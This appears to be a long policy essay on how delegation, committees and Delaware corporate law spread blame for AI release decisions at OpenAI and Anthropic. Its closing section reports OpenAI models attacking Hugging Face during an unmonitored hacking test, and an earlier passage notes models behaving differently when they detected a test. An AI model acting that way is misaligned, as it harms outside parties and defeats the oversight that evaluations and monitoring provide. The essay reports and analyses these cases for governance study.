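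In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to Bartling and Fischbacher's summary, the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders, so neither has much reason to avoid acting selfishly.

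Bartling and Fischbacher's allocators were assigned a delegate at random, while Hamman and colleagues' principals hired their own agents. Someone who hires repeatedly can keep the agents who share little and drop those who share a lot, without asking anyone to be selfish. A chief executive who appoints the people assessing a model could do the same. OpenAI's leadership, for example, could gradually make its SAG more agreeable by choosing whom to reappoint.

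In Oexl's experiment, about as many allocators chose an unfair split openly as used the delegate, and those who expected delegation to spare them more punishment were not significantly more likely to delegate. Oexl suggests that passing a harmful choice to someone else may feel wrong.

### Behaviour in groups where nobody is sure to be pivotal

Sharing a decision gives people a different excuse, which is that the outcome may not depend on their own choice. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered people in Bonn €10 each to let a healthy young mouse die. (The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise all have been gassed, but participants learned this only afterwards.) Of 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others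 would do, and all eight of a group's mice died if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% of people took it, and all the mice died.

The increase follows from a calculation. Let c be how bad a person would feel about causing the deaths, measured in multiples of what €10 is worth to them, and let p be the chance that the other seven members all refuse the money. Taking the money changes what happens to the mice only if the other seven refuse, so its expected moral downside is p × c. A person who cares only about consequences takes the money if p × c is at most 1. Someone for whom c is 4 would refuse when deciding alone, but would accept in a group if they thought p was below 25%.

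The true p was far lower than that. If the other seven had behaved like people deciding alone, 54% of whom refused, the chance that all seven refused would have been 0.54^7, or about 1.3%. Once people realise this, more of them take the money, which lowers p further and tempts others whose c is higher. In a second experiment, about giving up €10 so that a charity for children with cancer would get a donation, participants greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal, and more of them kept the money as they learned it was lower. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When the researchers unexpectedly repeated the choice, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone.

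But about 18% of those who were certain they would make no difference still refused the money. Companies would benefit from having such people on their safety committees, but these experiments suggest they are a minority.

The groups in Falk and colleagues' study resemble rival AI companies more than a board, because any one member could cause the harm alone, just as any one company can release a dangerous model whatever its competitors do. The argument that a rival would release such a model anyway has the same structure as the calculation about the mice, and it becomes more persuasive as more companies accept it. People inside companies make similar arguments. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide losses at the energy company Enron, as saying that the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, though he added that this did not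 excuse him.

Requiring every body's approval reverses the rule, so a single refusal prevents the harm. But each approval then matters only if all the others are given, so a chief executive who expects the safety committee to refuse can approve a reckless release and feel that little depends on it. The committee might be thinking the same about the board. None of these experiments tested that situation, but one version of the charity experiment suggests a remedy. Participants chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. About 95% kept the money if someone had already destroyed the donation, compared with roughly a third if it was still intact. If a company collects approvals one at a time and tells the last body that all the others have approved, that body knows its decision matters.

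When participants decided in sequence, however, 72.1% kept the money, and only 2 of 30 groups still had a donation at the end. One participant keeping the money, at any point in the sequence, was enough to eliminate the group's donation.

### Whom observers blame for a vote

Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, adapted the delegation game to a committee of three. Members voted publicly and in turn on whether to split 30 points equally with three receivers or to keep 9 each and leave the receivers 1 each. Two votes decided the outcome. One receiver could then take away up to seven points.

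When the unequal split won, receivers took an average of 2.12 points from the voter who completed the majority, 1.72 from others who had voted for it while the result was still open, 0.86 from those who added a third vote after it was settled, and 0.15 from those who had voted against it. Those who added an unneeded third vote therefore lost less than half as much as the voter who completed the majority, but still more than those who had voted against the split.

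The extra punishment for completing the majority is hard to justify, because in a two-to-one vote either member of the majority could have changed the outcome by voting the other way. Yet when the first and third members outvoted the second, receivers took 1.68 points from the first and 2.39 from the third. Some voters apparently anticipated the extra punishment. About a fifth of those who supported the unequal split when their vote was decisive voted against it when they could leave the decision to a later voter.

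This result may not be reliable. *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* (Kraus, 2023) extended the experiment and did not find that receivers punished the pivotal voter significantly more. Punishment depended instead on how unkind each person's vote was. Kraus also marked one of the splits as the default, and receivers punished people less for choosing it, but this effect did not hold once the analysis accounted for other motives for punishment. If this effect were real, people would be blamed less for letting a release go ahead under rules that make release the default.

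The person who proposes a decision may attract more blame than the one who casts the decisive vote. Raymond Duch, Wojtek Przepiorka and Randolph Stevenson (2015) gave committee members unequal numbers of votes and let one of them propose a decision. After an unfair decision, recipients mainly punished the proposer and the member with the most votes. The study found only weak evidence that they singled out members with a veto. This fits poorly with theories of group responsibility, which hold that someone who could have blocked a decision but didn't is as responsible as the person who proposed it.

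Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, asked 1,002 Americans about imaginary deaths. In one story, a climber notices that a friend's new harness is faulty, straps her into it anyway and asks her to go first. In another version, three people do this together. Participants thought each member of a group deserved less punishment than someone who acted alone, whether the death was intended or accidental. But when an attempt to kill failed, they judged group members as harshly as a lone attacker.

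Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people discount each group member's causal contribution to the harm, not how wicked the intention was. Earlier studies are less clear. One found that judges gave lone offenders longer sentences than group members for the same crime, but a follow-up experiment on robberies found no such difference. Another experiment, on unfair behaviour in games, also found no difference.

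Keshmirian and colleagues did not specify whether each member of the group had been necessary. They note that people generally attribute more responsibility when everyone's participation is necessary than when one person's would have been enough. If so, outsiders who understood that a release had needed three approvals should reduce the blame they give the three bodies by less than they would for three directors out of seven. But few people outside an AI company know how its approvals work.

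### Voters and officials

Elections show whether sharing power reduces blame when the stakes are real and the people are familiar. Comparing elections in 19 democracies, Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993) found that the economy affected the governing parties' votes more when responsibility was clear, for example because one cohesive party controlled policy. Voters found it harder to punish a government that shared power with coalition partners, or with an opposition that controlled another chamber of parliament. Bartling and colleagues note that Duch and Stevenson later reported a similar pattern, with voters more likely to attribute economic results to a single-party majority government than to a coalition.

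Later research has questioned what makes responsibility clear. A reanalysis by Terry Royed, Kevin Leyden and Stephen Borrelli (2000) did not support Powell and Whitten's conclusion. Sara Hobolt, James Tilley and Susan Banducci (2013) used surveys from 27 European countries to separate the effect of formally dividing power from the effect of government unity. They found that only unity affected how strongly voters punished or rewarded performance. Formal vetoes did not seem to confuse voters much if the government looked like a single team. Unity is probably also a better guide than the formal division of power to how the public would see an AI company. Most outsiders see Anthropic as one company with one chief executive, even though its trustees have formal powers over its board.

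Election results also reflect more than blame, since a voter may vote for the government despite a bad economy because the opposition seems worse. They are weak evidence of whether a board or a regulator would have trouble working out who was responsible, because a board, unlike a voter, can demand documents.

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes three ways officials try to avoid blame. They can influence how the public sees an event, by denying the harm or announcing it on a busy news day. They can arrange the organisation so that responsibility falls on someone else, by delegating, forming partnerships in which it is hard to tell who is in charge, or reorganising so that people move on before the results arrive. They can also choose policies that are easy to defend, such as following a fixed procedure when judgement would have served people better.

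The second method is old. Bartling and Fischbacher begin with Machiavelli's advice that princes should delegate unpopular measures and keep the popular ones for themselves. They also found a consulting firm that openly advertised temporary executives who would make painful changes and then leave, so that the permanent leaders could take over without the resentment. The economist Roland Vaubel argued that governments use the International Monetary Fund as a scapegoat for conditions they would rather not impose themselves.

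Hood's third method is perhaps the most tempting for an AI company, because the company has written rules for testing models. An executive can say that a model stayed below every danger threshold and that the company followed its framework, even if a sensible person would have worried about something the framework did not cover.

An arrangement that makes blame easier to avoid may exist for good reasons. Companies delegate the assessment of models because few chief executives could do it well, and they reorganise safety teams as the technology changes. Finding that nobody can trace a decision therefore doesn't show that anyone intended it to be untraceable. Whether the executive also passes on the credit is better evidence of an intent to avoid blame, since someone who delegates because the committee knows more has little reason to claim its successes.

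### How much of this applies to an AI company

The laboratory results probably overstate how much blame a chief executive could shift by delegating. The players were strangers who met once, whereas Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are famous and most people they might delegate to are not. OpenAI need not name the delegate, so Altman would probably get most of the public blame for a bad release, whoever approved it. People inside the company would know who the delegate was and might treat them as the receivers in Zurich treated delegates.

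A chief executive usually also sets the agenda by deciding which models to build and when to propose a release. If Duch and his colleagues are right, setting the agenda attracts blame even when other people have to agree. Sharing the decision then protects mainly the people who could have said no. A member of OpenAI's SSC or one of Anthropic's trustees might reasonably expect a disaster to end the chief executive's career before their own. Fear of public blame therefore gives them little incentive to use their vetoes, and a company that wants them to do so needs some other way of making them explain their decisions.

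The effect on blame is less clear when the harm is very large. The most anyone could gain in the Zurich experiments was about the price of a meal, and the deaths Keshmirian and colleagues asked about were fictional. A real catastrophe would lead to investigations, and investigators might look for everyone who contributed instead of settling on one culprit. Or they might be under pressure to name someone quickly, as the British government was after the death of Baby P.

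Observers in the experiments could also see who had chosen what, which is rare in companies. Some public bodies disclose this, such as the Bank of England, which publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates and says that members are individually accountable for their decisions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed to publishing how individual directors or committee members voted on a release.

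Visible votes matter most for reckless decisions that happen to turn out well. Receivers barely punished an allocator whose delegate turned out to be fair, and similarly, few people will ask who approved a dangerous release if nothing goes wrong. If each reckless release had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, a company could make 34 of them and still have an even chance of avoiding disaster. But people sometimes punish even when no harm results. Because receivers in the committee experiment had seen the votes, they could take about a point, and sometimes nearly one and a half, from a member who voted alone for the unequal split and lost.

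## What company law lets directors, officers and trustees pass to one another

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the duties of their directors and officers. If either company released a model that helped criminals shut down hospital computers, the company would probably pay most of any compensation the hospitals won. The people who approved the release would rarely pay anything. Delaware law lets directors rely on what officers and committees tell them, and it lets companies excuse most carelessness. Individuals risk their own money mainly when they act in bad faith, and a court must decide separately whether each person did.

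### Who can sue the people who decided

The hospitals could sue the company for negligence, though it might argue that the criminals caused the damage. The hospitals would have more trouble suing the directors, who are not personally liable for a company's wrongs just because they sat on its board. Because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, the company could pay the hospitals and then try to recover its loss from the people whose decision caused it.

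The board normally decides whether the company brings such a claim, which is awkward when the directors approved the release themselves. A stockholder can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), but usually must show that asking the board to sue would be futile. Under *United Food v. Zuckerberg* (2021), this requires that at least half of the directors (four on a seven-member board) gained personally from the alleged wrong, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone who gained or faces that liability.

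Voting for the release does not by itself disqualify a director from deciding whether the company should sue its chief executive over it. If the company's charter has an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, a careless vote creates no substantial likelihood of liability. The directors then keep control over the decision to sue, so the clause indirectly protects officers too. The independence of Anthropic's board could have a similar effect. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the LTBT can appoint four of the seven directors, and a stockholder would struggle to show that those four could not judge a claim against management fairly. They might still decide to sue, but nobody could easily force them to.

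A stockholder can get an explanation more easily than money. Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a stockholder with some evidence of wrongdoing can inspect company records, and the board's minutes often show whether the directors discussed a danger. Amendments in 2025 limited inspection mostly to formal records, such as minutes and the papers directors received. A stockholder could probably learn what the safety committee told the board, but might never see the messages in which an engineer warned the committee.

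### Relying on the test report

Delaware judges start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A claimant who cannot rebut this presumption loses, even if the decision turned out badly. To show that directors were careless, the claimant must prove gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

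Directors occasionally fail even this test. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of Trans Union approved a sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive and without a proper study of the company's value. The directors argued that they had relied on the presentation, but the Delaware Supreme Court did not consider it a report that deserved reliance and held them personally liable.

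Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, on subjects they reasonably believe are within the expert's competence. In the hypothetical company, the board could therefore point to the safety committee's approval, and the committee could point to the test report. The staff who wrote the report could reply that they had only run the tests requested and had approved nothing.

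The Delaware Supreme Court set limits on this defence in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000). It fails if the directors did not actually rely on the expert, did not rely in good faith, or overlooked something so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert had advised. The missing section on attacks could meet that last condition if everyone in the industry knew that hacking was the model's greatest danger. A committee member who had noticed the gap and kept quiet would have a weaker defence, because relying on a report one knows to be incomplete is hard to call good faith.

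Section 141(e) mentions directors and committee members but not officers. Officers owe the same basic duties as directors, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), but a chief executive who relied on subordinates must defend that reliance without the section's express protection. OpenAI's SSC belongs to the Foundation's board, so the company's directors could not simply claim under the section that they relied on a committee of their own board. They would probably have to argue that the SSC was an outside expert chosen carefully on the company's behalf.

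An adviser sometimes has to pay for a board's breach of duty when the directors do not. In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an award of about $76 million against a bank that had advised the board of Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, on its sale. The directors had breached their duty of care after the bank knowingly misled them, but an exculpation clause protected the directors and not the bank. An outside laboratory might face a similar claim if it deceived a board about a model's safety, but not if it was only careless. The company could still sue a careless laboratory for breach of contract.

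### Who pays for carelessness

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors and their insurers, and in 1986 Delaware let companies put exculpation clauses in their charters. Most large Delaware companies added them. In 2022 the state allowed similar clauses for senior officers, but only against claims that stockholders bring on their own behalf. An officer can still owe damages for gross negligence in a suit brought by the company or on its behalf, as most suits over costly business decisions are.

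| Who is sued | Can a clause excuse gross negligence? | Can a clause excuse bad faith? |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Yes | No |
| Senior officer, by stockholders for their own loss | Yes | No |
| Senior officer, by or for the company | No | No |
| Trustee, under a trust agreement | Yes | Yes, unless it amounts to wilful misconduct |

On paper, a chief executive who carelessly approves a release is more exposed to liability than directors who approve it just as carelessly. A chief executive who is also a director can use the directors' protection only for what they did as a director. The 2022 law also covers only certain officers, such as the chief executive, the finance chief and those a public company must name in its pay disclosures. A safety officer does not automatically qualify, even if their approval counts as much as the chief executive's.

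Courts examine directors one by one partly because exculpation depends on what each director knew and intended, which can differ even among directors at the same meeting. In *Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that, for each protected director, a claimant must make out a case that the exculpation clause does not cover. Showing that the board as a whole approved something unfair is not enough.

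Directors who vote the same way can face different liability. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held a director with financial expertise liable for voting for a buyout at a price he had reason to know was too low. It exculpated several colleagues who had voted the same way but lacked that knowledge. In a release decision, the director most likely to be liable might therefore be the one who understood AI best. This seems fair to the other directors, but it gives cautious experts a reason to stay off the board and gives the other directors little reason to learn more.

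Even people without exculpation rarely pay from their own pockets. A Delaware company can indemnify directors and officers who acted in good faith, which means paying their legal bills and often what they owe. It cannot indemnify them for a judgment in a suit brought on its own behalf, since it would be handing back the money it had just won, but it can buy insurance that covers such judgments. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found in *Outside Director Liability* (2006) only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything themselves. Insurance policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion usually applies only after a final judgment, and most defendants settle before that.

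### The duty to watch for danger

A board can also cause harm by never making a decision. In *Caremark* (1996), a health-care company had paid about $250 million after its employees allegedly made illegal payments to doctors, and stockholders sued the directors for not noticing. The Court of Chancery approved a small settlement but said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to such problems. The judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

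Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a claimant must prove that the directors either utterly failed to set up any system for reporting or controls, or had one and consciously ignored the information it produced. The claimant must also prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. That knowledge makes the failure a form of disloyalty, so no exculpation clause can excuse it.

For more than a decade, few such claims succeeded. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let stockholders sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell's managers inspected its plants and received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for being told about food safety. The court held that the managers' efforts did not replace the need for a board-level system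 to monitor it, particularly when food safety was "mission critical" to a company that only made ice cream.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and according to the complaint, the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing.

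Courts still dismiss most oversight claims before the parties exchange evidence. In Delaware, only around ten got past that stage between 2019 and 2023, and those that do usually settle. The easiest claim to plead is that no oversight system existed, so a company with many oversight bodies has an advantage. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*), and OpenAI has the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). A claimant against either company would therefore have to prove that the directors knew of a specific warning and deliberately did nothing.

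Poor oversight alone does not make directors liable. In 2020, hackers used the software company SolarWinds to reach its customers, and stockholders sued, alleging that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed their claim in 2022 because the company had committees responsible for cybersecurity, their failings did not amount to bad faith, and the complaint did not show that the company had broken the law. An AI company whose model helped criminals attack hospitals would argue that, like SolarWinds, it was a victim of other people's crimes. That argument became weaker in January 2026, when California began to require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. A director who knowingly lets a company ignore its framework may now be letting it break the law.

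In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery extended the oversight duty to officers. Stockholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. The court held that officers must look for serious problems within their own areas, which for a chief executive means the whole company, and report them upwards. An officer responsible for catastrophic risk who learned that testers had skipped the cyberattack tests would therefore have to report it, even if the board had never asked.

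The court nevertheless later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem. Since the directors no longer faced liability, the stockholders could not show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue Fairhurst, and the court dismissed that claim too. The court had recognised an officer's duty, but the board still decided whether to enforce it.

### Public benefit corporations

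Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must ultimately serve the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh those interests alongside the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter (Richards, Layton & Finger, *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs*, 2026). In principle, the hospitals' interests should therefore count when Anthropic's directors consider a release.

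The hospitals cannot enforce this, because the law expressly gives affected people no claim against the directors. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when a 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. Anthropic listed its shares in November at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and since then about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million at that price, have been enough.

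Even when a stockholder can sue, the legal standard favors the directors. The law treats directors as having met their duties in a balancing decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not decide something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict. Balancing the interests badly does not automatically count as bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise, so an exculpation clause can still protect directors from damages, though the stockholder might win a court order.

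The Court of Chancery considered these protections on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, had run short of cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million and converted the debt it owed them into shares, which raised their combined stake from around 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026). Other stockholders sued, alleging that the committee of independent directors that evaluated the deal had breached its duties.

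A 1986 ruling known as *Revlon* requires the directors of an ordinary company to seek the best price reasonably available when they sell control of it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered so much that the directors could hardly have refused, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the site. The court held that *Revlon* does not bind directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs). It suggested that judges might review such deals under "PBC enhanced scrutiny" but, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, never worked out what that would involve. The stockholders had failed to overcome the protection for balancing decisions, and the court dismissed their case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

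In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, which also advises Anthropic, read the decision as giving significant protection to informed and disinterested boards. That seems right for a sale. It is less clear how a court would treat a dangerous release, since the claimants in *Drakes Landing* wanted the directors to pay more attention to stockholders, not to the public. The law firm Weil notes that there are still few Delaware cases on these directors' duties.

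More duties can make each one harder to enforce. If stockholders criticise a director for delaying a model, the director can cite the danger to hospitals, and if they criticise the director for releasing it, the director can cite the revenue. *Drakes Landing* replaced a fairly definite duty, to get the best price, with a much vaguer one. This happens because the law does not rank the three interests. OpenAI's agreement with California, however, excludes revenue from safety questions, so adding that duty made the others easier to judge. The extra duties also do not excuse a board that failed to inform itself, because the protection covers only informed decisions. A claimant would therefore point to the section missing from the test report, and the directors would cite section 141(e) in their defence.

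### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust

The LTBT's trustees can replace directors who approve a dangerous model, but few people can go to court if the trustees fail to act. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a goal and has no beneficiaries who could sue. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its listing documents in October 2026. Sharma reports that outside stockholders can enforce the agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the eligible votes, have held them continuously for at least a year, and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Shares that the trustees own and the founders' special Class F share do not count towards the total.

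A 10% stake in a company of Anthropic's size would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. An investor who first bought shares in the November 2026 offering could not qualify before November 2027, and would lose the right to sue by selling during the case. Large funds could combine their holdings, but they would have to stay invested in a company whose oversight they were challenging. The threshold applies only to enforcing the trust agreement, so smaller stockholders can still bring the other claims.

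Sharma lists three others with their own right to enforce the agreement: the trustees, the company, and the holder of the Class F share, a company the founders own. If the trustees ignored a reckless release, the people best placed to sue them would be other trustees, the management that made the release, or the founders, who include the chief executive. None of them is an obvious choice to complain that the trustees were too lenient with management.

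The trustees could not easily claim that they could not have learned about the danger. They can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' secrets (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). But this right does not itself oblige them to ask, and their personal liability is probably slight. Delaware lets a trust agreement excuse trustees for anything short of wilful misconduct, which the law defines narrowly enough to exclude recklessness. The trustees might also have duties as controlling stockholders, because they hold shares that elect most of the board, but since 2025 Delaware has barred damages against controlling stockholders for carelessness alone.

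The trustees are more exposed to investors who think they are too strict. A supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, which appeared before the October filing. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, calls this a kill switch and thinks it makes the arrangement workable, because the trustees will back down if investors strongly object. Fried is probably right about the incentive, but the public has no comparable way to hold trustees accountable for letting a dangerous model through, while investors can hold them accountable for delaying a profitable one.

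### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity and has no stockholders. State attorneys general enforce charities' purposes on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general oversees the Foundation because it is incorporated there, and California's does because it operates and holds charitable assets there. Either can investigate and, if the directors misuse those assets or abandon the mission, ask a court to remove them, order them to comply or make them repay losses. OpenAI therefore has an outside enforcer who can act without owning shares, which Anthropic's trust lacks.

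Both attorneys general attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. California's conditions are in the memorandum OpenAI signed, so California's attorney general could presumably sue to enforce it as well as rely on charity law. If the SSC knew that a model could help someone attack hospitals and still let the release go ahead, an attorney general could demand the committee's records and ask whether the Foundation's directors had put the mission first, as the memorandum requires on safety matters.

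An attorney general cannot replace the company's directors, though, and would normally have to act through the Foundation, which appoints them. The Foundation also owns 26% of the company, so it could sue as a stockholder over the balancing duty. But many of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be deciding whether to sue themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that such directors could be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

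One weakness of relying on public officials is that nobody can compel them to act. A hospital that suffered an attack could complain to an attorney general but probably could not enforce the memorandum. Officials can also renegotiate. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the two attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard for the company to list its shares at a good price. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke either company's charter if that company abuses its powers. It is hard to imagine a court doing that over one release, and revocation would punish the company without identifying who was at fault.

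### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's listing gave named people new duties to investors. Anyone who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained a serious falsehood or omission. The company is liable even if the mistake was innocent. Its directors and the officers who signed the statement are also liable, unless they can prove they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it was true. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, so the theoretical maximum is about $93.5 billion, based on the 1.127 billion shares Anthropic (2026) reported selling at $83 each.

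Directors cannot pass this duty to management as easily as they can pass a judgement about risk. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court considered each director of a bowling-alley builder separately. One outside director had joined about a month before the offering and relied on executives' assurances that the business was sound. The court held him liable because he had investigated almost nothing himself. Directors face a lower standard for parts of the offering document that an expert such as an auditor has formally certified, but a company's own description of its model testing would not normally qualify.

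The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must also certify in writing, with each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge the report contains no material falsehood and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls. Knowingly certifying a false report can be a crime. The rule does not require an officer in charge of catastrophic risk to sign, and the certification covers what the company told investors, not whether a model was safe to release.

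A company can therefore reduce its liability by publishing its dangers, because investors who read about them could hardly complain later that they weren't told. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) recounts that Anthropic's prospectus warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that it does not monitor every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2021, in a case about a security flaw at Google, that a warning that something might happen can mislead if it has already happened. Anthropic's warnings could also hurt its directors in an oversight suit, because they would show that the directors knew about the dangers.

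Listing does less to make the board independent. Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the requirement that most directors be independent. The trust's power to elect most of the board partly substitutes for that requirement.

If the model did shut down hospitals and Anthropic's share price fell, investors could sue over what the company had written about its safety testing. For statements made after the offering, they would generally have to prove that someone had lied or been reckless about the truth. They would not have to prove that releasing the model was wrong, and a chief executive who released a dangerous model but described it accurately might owe them nothing.

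## Who answered when decisions at AI companies went wrong

When a decision at OpenAI or Anthropic has gone wrong or caused a dispute, someone has usually explained it in public but seldom named the person who made it. The companies mostly write "we", and their internal bodies have rarely blamed one another openly. Their written approval rules have mattered less than one might expect, because most of the trouble came from testing models and the rules mainly cover releasing them.

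The episodes are easier to compare if we ask who had the authority to decide, who knew, who explained the decision in public, who faced consequences, and whether anyone said another body was responsible.

### The India test and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. The two companies had a joint safety board that was meant to approve such tests first. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, has said that the safety board had not approved this one. Microsoft initially told the *New York Times* that the test had not used GPT-4, but later conceded that it had and that the joint board had not reviewed the test in advance.

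Responsibility should be easiest to trace when a decision requires approval, and in one respect the rule worked. Once the facts came out, the approval was clearly missing, so nobody had to argue about what the joint board's silence had meant. But the rule did not stop the test or bring it to the attention of the people who could question Altman. OpenAI's directors reportedly heard about the test from an employee, not from him. Toner has also said that Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She lost her seat when he returned, so she is hardly a neutral witness on what he told the board, but she is not the only source for the missing approval.

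The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It had clear authority to do so but explained its decision badly. Stokel-Walker recounts that the directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public no examples. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, had already said publicly that he regretted taking part.

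The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and reported in March 2024. It concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. These findings left nobody clearly at fault. The review was the closest thing to an independent forum in the affair, but OpenAI had commissioned it and published only a summary.

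Trust and safety are also not entirely separate issues. If directors cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them about safety procedures, they cannot oversee safety, and they would need to hear about events like the India test. The dismissal may have concerned the board's ability to notice dangers, even if no particular danger prompted it.

The board was the only body with the formal power to discipline Altman, and it fired him. Pressure from people who had no vote on the board got him reinstated within a week. A director considering the same step today would presumably remember that most of the directors who fired him had to leave the board.

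### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

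It is hard to say whose approval the test needed. The most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had no release to halt, and its power over internal use is unsettled. In its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the SSC on new controls, and later that it would take its completed review to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Both bodies therefore had a role afterwards, but it is unclear from the disclosure whether either knew beforehand that the company ran such tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off.

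One senior person, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, did give a reason for the failure. He said in August that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated it, and added that with AI "you should expect the unexpected" (Constantin reported both remarks). This was a frank admission but a weak excuse, because someone who expects the unexpected has a reason to monitor a model whatever they think it can do.

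*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post that OpenAI (2026) published on 18 August, reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. Neither this post nor the July disclosure identifies who decided what to monitor, and both list the author as "OpenAI".

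OpenAI followed with a technical report later in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it contained essentially none of the employees' reasoning. If that is right, the report explained much of what the models did but very little of what staff were thinking when they set up the test. OpenAI had also asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour and publish their findings. They could ask awkward questions, but publicity was the only consequence they could impose.

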